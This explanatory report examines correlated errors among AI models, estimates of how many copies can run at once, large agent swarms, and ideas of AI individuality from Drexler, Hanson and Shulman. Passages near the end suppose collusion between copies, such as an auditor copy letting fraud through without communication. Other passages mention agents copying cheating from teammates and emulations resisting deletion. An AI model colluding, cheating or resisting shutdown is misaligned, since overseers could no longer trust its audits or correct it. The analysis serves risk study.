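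A different prompt can reduce the repetition. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that could be classified. That share fell to about 35 per cent when the researchers told the models to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would say. However, the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified. Still, companies that write their own system prompts can get somewhat more variety from a model than it gives by default.

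### Different strengths with common errors

The leaderboard and error studies can both be right, because averages over eight broad categories cannot show whether models fail on the same questions, which the error studies measure. A developer may be relatively strong in programming for years while its models still fail on many of the same programming questions as other developers' models, as in the example of the two models that shared 20 of their 30 errors.

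OpenRouter users are using models from a growing number of developers, but those models may still make the same errors. A company that divides its work among three developers is better protected against a price rise or an outage at one of them, but not necessarily against a mistake that all three developers' models make.

The studies also cover different models. Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from models released before 2025, including many small open-weight ones, whereas the Arena data run to September 2026. Today's best models may share more or fewer errors than those earlier models did. The tendency of more accurate models to share more errors suggests that today's best models share more, but it is uncertain how much of that trend comes from the models and how much from the tests.

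### Why separate developers build similar models

Models may be similar because they share training data. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four companies' models made similar errors about 300 writing systems, and attributes this to the web text that all four companies used for training. That is plausible for obscure facts, since a mistake on a few widely copied web pages would reach every developer. But similar errors alone don't show whether the cause is shared data or shared methods.

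Data alone probably do not explain why models' answers are so narrow. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) reports 85,334 different words in a set of human-written reviews, but only about 19,000 to 34,000 in reviews by a Llama 2 chat model, depending on the settings. Something in training or in the way the model produced text had removed variety present in human writing. One possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues found that the link between models' accuracy and the similarity of their mistakes was stronger in models that had had instruction training. Changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to remove this link.

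Distillation can pass one developer's errors to another, and outsiders may not know it has happened. In the Helm data, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two and do not say that one derives from the other, but agreement this close is unlikely to be a coincidence.

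Developers may also be selecting for the same test results. In the contest model, all of them respond to the same weights, so whoever decides what a leaderboard counts can influence every developer. If developers keep only the training methods that raise their scores, their models will tend to end up similar, even if they never see one another's work.

A few institutions have most of the influence over these tests. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, compared the makers of models with the makers of benchmarks. More than 150 organisations had released a foundation model by early 2025, 95 of them for the first time in 2023. The researchers scored each benchmark by its citations and its popularity among programmers, then divided the score among its creators' institutions. The Gini coefficient of the institutions'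 totals was 0.89, close to the maximum of 1, and three countries produced 83 per cent of the benchmarks. These figures are approximate, because the researchers used a language model to estimate where each creator had worked.

The tests may still reward different things. The number of benchmark categories grew from one in 2016 to fourteen in 2024, and one institution could write both a mathematics test and a test of social bias. Common benchmarks are also useful because buyers would struggle to compare models without them. The danger is greater if developers neglect what the popular tests leave out.

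Using models to grade other models may also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41. If developers use such judges to choose training data or to reward answers, behaviours that resemble the judge's are more likely to spread.

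Introducing new benchmarks more often could weaken this effect. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, doing so made influence less concentrated, while stronger penalties for tuning models to existing benchmarks made little difference.

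## Estimates and theory of running copies: how few models can make a large population

A mistake that several models share does more harm when many copies of those models are running. Training determines how many kinds of model exist, while the number of copies depends on how much computing power developers have to run them and how much work customers want done.

### Why one model can have so many copies

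Developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, but a running instance needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Training a model with N parameters (weights) on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. Chips that finished the training in T seconds could therefore go on to generate

6ND / (2N × T) = 3D / T

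tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same chips could then generate 5.2 million tokens a second, enough for about 150,000 copies that each write 35 tokens a second. The real number might be several times lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train.

*Counting AGIs* reviews earlier estimates of this kind. Tom Davidson, for example, calculated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could generate 3 million tokens a second. He took ten tokens a second as a person's speed, which gave 300,000 copies.

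New kinds of model appear much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10^26 operations to train. If current trends continue, there will be about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The count leaves out models that have not been publicly announced or whose training compute Epoch AI cannot estimate. Even so, a few hundred models is far fewer than the millions of copies that one developer can run.

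The number of running copies also depends on demand, because idle chips run none. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it comes from totals that mix large and small models. If it is nearly right, the supply of chips will increasingly limit the number of copies.

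### An estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed more about its computing capacity than its rivals have, so it is the easiest developer to make an estimate for. The estimate starts from Epoch AI's model of how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI calibrated its model against 111 real tests. It estimated that the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Longer inputs slow the chips down because they have to read the stored context again for every new token.

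There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025. Each equals 2.53 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, so they equaled 8.6 million H100s in total. Dividing total output by this number gives the output per H100-equivalent in the table.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1.25 million | 2.19 million |
| Share that serves users | Half | Half |
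| Input per request | 128,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Output per H100-equivalent, running Kimi K2.6 | 58 tokens a second | 2,325 tokens a second |
| Cost per token, compared with Kimi K2.6 | 3.75 times | The same |
| Average use of capacity | Half | All |
| Speed of each copy | 35 tokens a second | 35 tokens a second |
| **Copies at once** | **About 140,000** | **About 73 million** |

The 3.75 comes from prices. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens of output, which Epoch AI guesses was close to what it cost to run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30, and Epoch AI guesses that half of this was profit, which would make its running cost $15, or 3.75 times Kimi K2.6's. The low case leaves half the capacity free for busy hours, an assumption taken from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026).

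The high case is about 500 times the low one. The length of the input accounts for a factor of 40, so the number of copies depends heavily on whether they are answering short questions or working as agents that process a long record. The high case is also an overestimate because many of OpenAI's chips were older and lacked the fast 4-bit arithmetic in Epoch AI's model. The median estimate of OpenAI's capacity and an input of 25,000 tokens, which is typical of programming agents, give about 2.3 million copies if the low case's other assumptions are kept.

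OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, so the figures for late 2026 are probably several times higher. The number of copies also depends partly on how fast they run, since the same chips can often run either more copies slowly or fewer quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

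### From copies to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025, estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match on tasks the models can do. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equivalent to 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that measure it would match only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

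One running copy can equal several human workers or less than one, depending on the measure. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day. It equals nearly 13 people by thinking speed, but between 0.4 and 4 people on the software tasks. The comparison by tasks seems more useful to an employer, who pays for finished work.

01.me estimated that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's median for OpenAI alone. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, partly because 01.me assumes that a worker produces 57.6 million tokens a month. That is about 2.9 million per working day, 12 times what Epoch AI allows for a person's thoughts. One of 01.me's methods also starts from what customers pay, so it measures demand, whereas Epoch AI estimated how many the hardware could support.

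Some employers already use about one copy per employee. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to roughly a million tokens of output per person per day. One copy writing continuously at 35 tokens a second would take about eight hours to produce that much.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can reach unlimited speeds under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, each averaged 41 tokens a second, close to the speed assumed in the table. They wrote about 48,000 tokens per message,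 so most of the output was probably private work rather than discussion.

The group of ten thousand copies was small compared with what OpenAI could run. It was about 7 per cent of the low case, although the internal model may have been more expensive to run than the one assumed there. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the successful effort would have cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent per hour.

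All the agents ran on one internal model, so OpenAI had to create variety in other ways. It told some groups to try to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to try to prove that they do not. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, its programming agent, to collect their most useful findings and pass them on. Shared errors were less of a problem than they would be in forecasting, because one correct proof was enough and a computer could check it. If 10,000 copies had instead averaged their forecasts of an election, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the average would have been only as reliable as that of ten independent forecasters.

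Anthropic ran a smaller group that month, of about 950 Claude agents. They searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern in viruses that resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing system. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). A search like this suits identical copies because they can divide the list, at about 210 enzymes each. But if Claude tends to overlook some kind of pattern, all 950 agents will probably overlook it.

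Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human direction as only "high-level". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who says his unpublished doctoral work described the same pattern, suspects that people guided the search more than that. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, but not how easily one company assembled them. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equivalent to ten years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's took the equivalent of more than 400 years.

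### What counts as one individual

The machines that run a group like OpenAI's, which is naturally described as 10,000 individuals, need not hold 10,000 copies of the model. By Epoch AI's estimates, one rack of 72 Blackwell chips can run Kimi K2.6 at about 400,000 tokens a second on short inputs. That is enough for some 11,000 conversations at once, all using a single 500-gigabyte set of weights in the rack's memory. Each conversation adds only its own stored record of 8,000 tokens, which takes up about 0.28 gigabytes.

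The weights are therefore one candidate for what counts as an individual. They contain nearly all of the model's knowledge, and anyone who wants to remove a bad behavior from every copy has to change them. But OpenAI replaced the weights during the Navier–Stokes effort, when a further-trained version of its model became available, and the agents continued the work. Counting by weights would mean that a new individual took over the proof partway through.

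A running copy is closer to what people mean by an agent, since two copies can know different things or work against each other. A copy may last only a few minutes, and a customer who talks to the same assistant every day deals with a new copy each time.

Customers recognise a persistent character, meaning a manner and perhaps saved memories that continue from one copy to the next. A character can outlast its weights, as some of GPT-4o's warmth did when OpenAI built it into later models. One set of weights can also produce many characters, because a different system prompt is often enough to create a new one. The fourth candidate is a whole system of models and tools, which may do things that none of its parts could do alone.

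A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* fears that counting AI instances may be like asking how many computers are inside your computer. The commenter imagines a fleet of copies that send anything new or difficult they encounter to a central training system, which sends back an updated model within hours. All the copies would soon know what any one of them had learned, so the boundary between them would matter less.

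Counting can still be useful. Biologists have a similar problem with aspens, where thousands of trunks can grow from one root system. They call each trunk a ramet and the whole clone a genet, and they count whichever suits the question. For example, a forester would count trunks to estimate timber but clones to assess the risk from a disease.

A practical test for AI is to find out what would have to change for a behaviour to stop. Suppose an agent commits fraud. If a fresh copy with the same instructions also commits fraud, the cause is in the weights or the instructions. If the fresh copy behaves well, the first one may have picked up the idea from something it read, as agents did when they copied cheating from their teammates' files. Shutting down that copy would then help only if the others could no longer read the same material.

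### Drexler's compound systems

Drexler thinks it is a mistake to look for one lasting individual. His 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes advanced AI as a collection of services. A company that wanted a bridge might use one model to propose designs, a simulator to test them under load, another model to look for weaknesses and a third to estimate costs. Each would have a defined task and limited time and computing power, and the arrangement would end when the design was finished. Developing new AI could also be a set of services, so AI could improve quickly without any single system improving itself.

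Today's products partly fit this description. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, can connect to models, datasets and tools that a laboratory already uses. A researcher can save a sequence of steps as a skill that is available in later sessions. The Navier–Stokes effort also used a compound system. OpenAI's internal model found the proof, Codex combined the groups' findings, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

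These examples also show a limit of Drexler's picture. A single model in many roles did nearly all the work on the proof, and all three components came from OpenAI. A compound system can have a hundred parts from one lineage, so it brings variety only if its builders choose different models for different parts. They will do that if specialised models are cheaper or better at the job, but they have little reason to if one general model is the best at everything.

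Claude Science's inherited skills also weaken the claim that nothing lasts from one task to the next. Whether a skill spreads depends on whether researchers keep finding it useful, not on which model runs it. This selection among procedures doesn't give the system as a whole a drive to survive, but it can preserve a faulty method as easily as a good one.

### Hanson's clans

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines a population made of copies. Engineers learn to emulate a human brain on a computer before they understand how it works. Each emulation, or em, has the memories and personality of the person whose brain was scanned. Employers can't design a better worker, but they can choose an outstanding one and copy it as often as they like.

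Hanson's prediction follows from competition for work. Because ems are cheap to copy, their wages fall to about the cost of the hardware they run on, and an em slightly less productive than its rivals can't earn even that. Hanson therefore expected most ems to descend from fewer than about a thousand people, although billions could have volunteered. This is competitive exclusion, and copies of more than one person survive because different kinds of work act as separate niches.

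Hanson called all the copies of one person a clan. He expected the members to know one another's habits and weaknesses unusually well and to trust each other more than most families do. A clan might share a reputation, pool money and take responsibility for what its members did. He also expected many ems to be "spurs", copies that split off for a few hours' work and then end or retire.

### Shulman's superorganisms

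Carl Shulman took the idea of short-lived copies further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), arguing that competition would favour superorganisms made up of ems. A superorganism is a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for the whole, as worker ants do for their colony.

An employer could train an em, save it when it was rested and at its best, and start every new job from that saved state. Deleting the working copy after each job would avoid tired workers and prevent that copy from leaking secrets later. The employer could also run thousands of tests on the saved em to learn how its future copies would probably behave. But this works only with ems that accept deletion. Those that resisted would be more expensive to use, so employers would make fewer copies of them.

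Shulman expected such groups to be more capable and better coordinated than groups of ordinary people, and so more dangerous if their values differed from ours. He also thought they might help solve global coordination problems. For example, two rivals that could both inspect and test the same saved em might trust its copies to enforce a treaty.

### How far this applies to language models

The copying itself applies fully to language models, which already work much as Shulman described. Every conversation starts from the same saved weights, which the developer has tested, and by default leaves them unchanged. Developers built their services this way from the start, without needing generations of selection to get a model that would accept it.

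Hanson expects few em clans because employers could pick the best from billions of candidates. Frontier models are also few, but because each costs so much to train. If training became cheap, the number of language-model lineages could rise, whereas cheaper brain scans would probably not add many em clans. Language models are also easier to change. A developer whose model falls behind can retrain it or copy a rival's method, while an em clan that falls behind may have no remedy.

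The comparison is weakest on loyalty. Members of an em clan would remember the same childhood and have human feelings about one another. Copies of a language model are trained on the same data, but nobody has shown that this makes them reliably favour one another. Users can also instruct copies to oppose each other, for example if a law firm has two copies argue opposite sides of a case.

An em that earned its own wages could save them, buy hardware and make more copies of itself, but a language model's earnings go to its developer or to the company that uses it. The developer is therefore the closest equivalent to the head of a clan, and copies that seem loyal to their clan may be obeying one owner. The 10,000 mathematical agents, for example, worked towards one goal because OpenAI gave it to them. Shulman's argument becomes more relevant if AI systems acquire lasting goals of their own,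 since they could then coordinate without an owner.

### Three ways a large population could be organised

A population of ten million agents might consist of a few large groups of near-identical copies, many specialised descendants of a few ancestors, or many independent lineages. An observer would need to know more than the agents' names and jobs to tell which.

| Structure | Evidence that would reveal it |
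|---|---|
| A few large groups of near-identical copies | Usage records trace most tokens to a few sets of weights, and products from many companies change on the day a developer updates its model |
| Many specialised descendants of a few ancestors | Agents differ in manner and skills but share rare errors, and their weights remain close to a common ancestor's |
| Many independent lineages | Developers can document separate training runs, and one model's failure on a question says little about the others once its difficulty is taken into account |

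Closed models resemble the large groups, and the fine-tuned open-weight models on Hugging Face resemble the descendants. Frontier developers train their models separately, but the models are less independent than that suggests because they share errors.

Correlation affects whether agents fail together more than how many fail on average. Suppose a malicious instruction has a 1 per cent chance of working on any given model, and a million agents receive it. On average, 10,000 will obey, however many models they are split among. If they all run one model, there is a 1 per cent chance that all million obey and a 99 per cent chance that none do. If they are split equally among three independent models, the chance that at least one group obeys rises to about 3 per cent, but the chance that all three do falls to one in a million. If they are split equally among a thousand independent models, usually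 about ten models, running about 10,000 agents, will obey.

More lineages therefore help if society can cope with 10,000 bad agents but not with a million. They make things worse if a single bad agent could cause a catastrophe, for example by releasing a dangerous virus, because some lineage will almost certainly fail. Specialised descendants fall between these cases. If half of the 1 per cent comes from flaws in the ancestor and half from each buyer's fine-tuning, the chance that a whole large family obeys is about 0.5 per cent. Such a family is slower to repair, however, because thousands of separate owners would each have to fix their own descendant, while one developer can update a closed model everywhere within a day.

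The structure also affects collusion, where AI systems cooperate against the people they work for. A company might use one AI system to do its accounts and another to audit them. If both are copies of the same model, and that model tends to excuse a certain kind of fraud, the auditor may let the fraud through without any communication between them. The copies also wouldn't need to be taught a secret signal, because each can predict what the other will do from what it would do in the other's place.

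Drexler argued in 2019 that people can readily prevent collusion by using systems with different training, information and objectives, and by limiting what they can tell one another. Independent lineages would make collusion easier to prevent. But separate training may not be enough, since models from different companies often make the same choices, such as picking a river as a metaphor for time. Two agents that needed to agree on a code word without talking could do quite well if each picked the most obvious one. Differences in what the agents know and what they gain from reporting each other may protect against collusion better than separate training does.

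Today the parties to a bargain over AI systems are mostly the systems' owners. If a few large groups of copies do most of the work, a government can negotiate with a handful of companies, but each company could withdraw a large part of the workforce at once. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that others have downloaded, so power over its descendants lies more with whoever owns the chips. If there are many independent lineages, no party is as dominant, but agreements are harder to reach because the number of pairs of developers rises from six with four developers to almost half a million with a thousand.

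Agents now also negotiate on their owners' behalf, and an agent can be at a disadvantage if the other side has access to the same model. A buyer who knows which model a seller's agent runs on can rehearse the negotiation thousands of times with copies of it and look for arguments that make it concede. Even if the seller hides its instructions and lowest price, the buyer can still learn the model's tendencies from the copies. A company that negotiates for large sums therefore has some reason to pay for a model that few others have.
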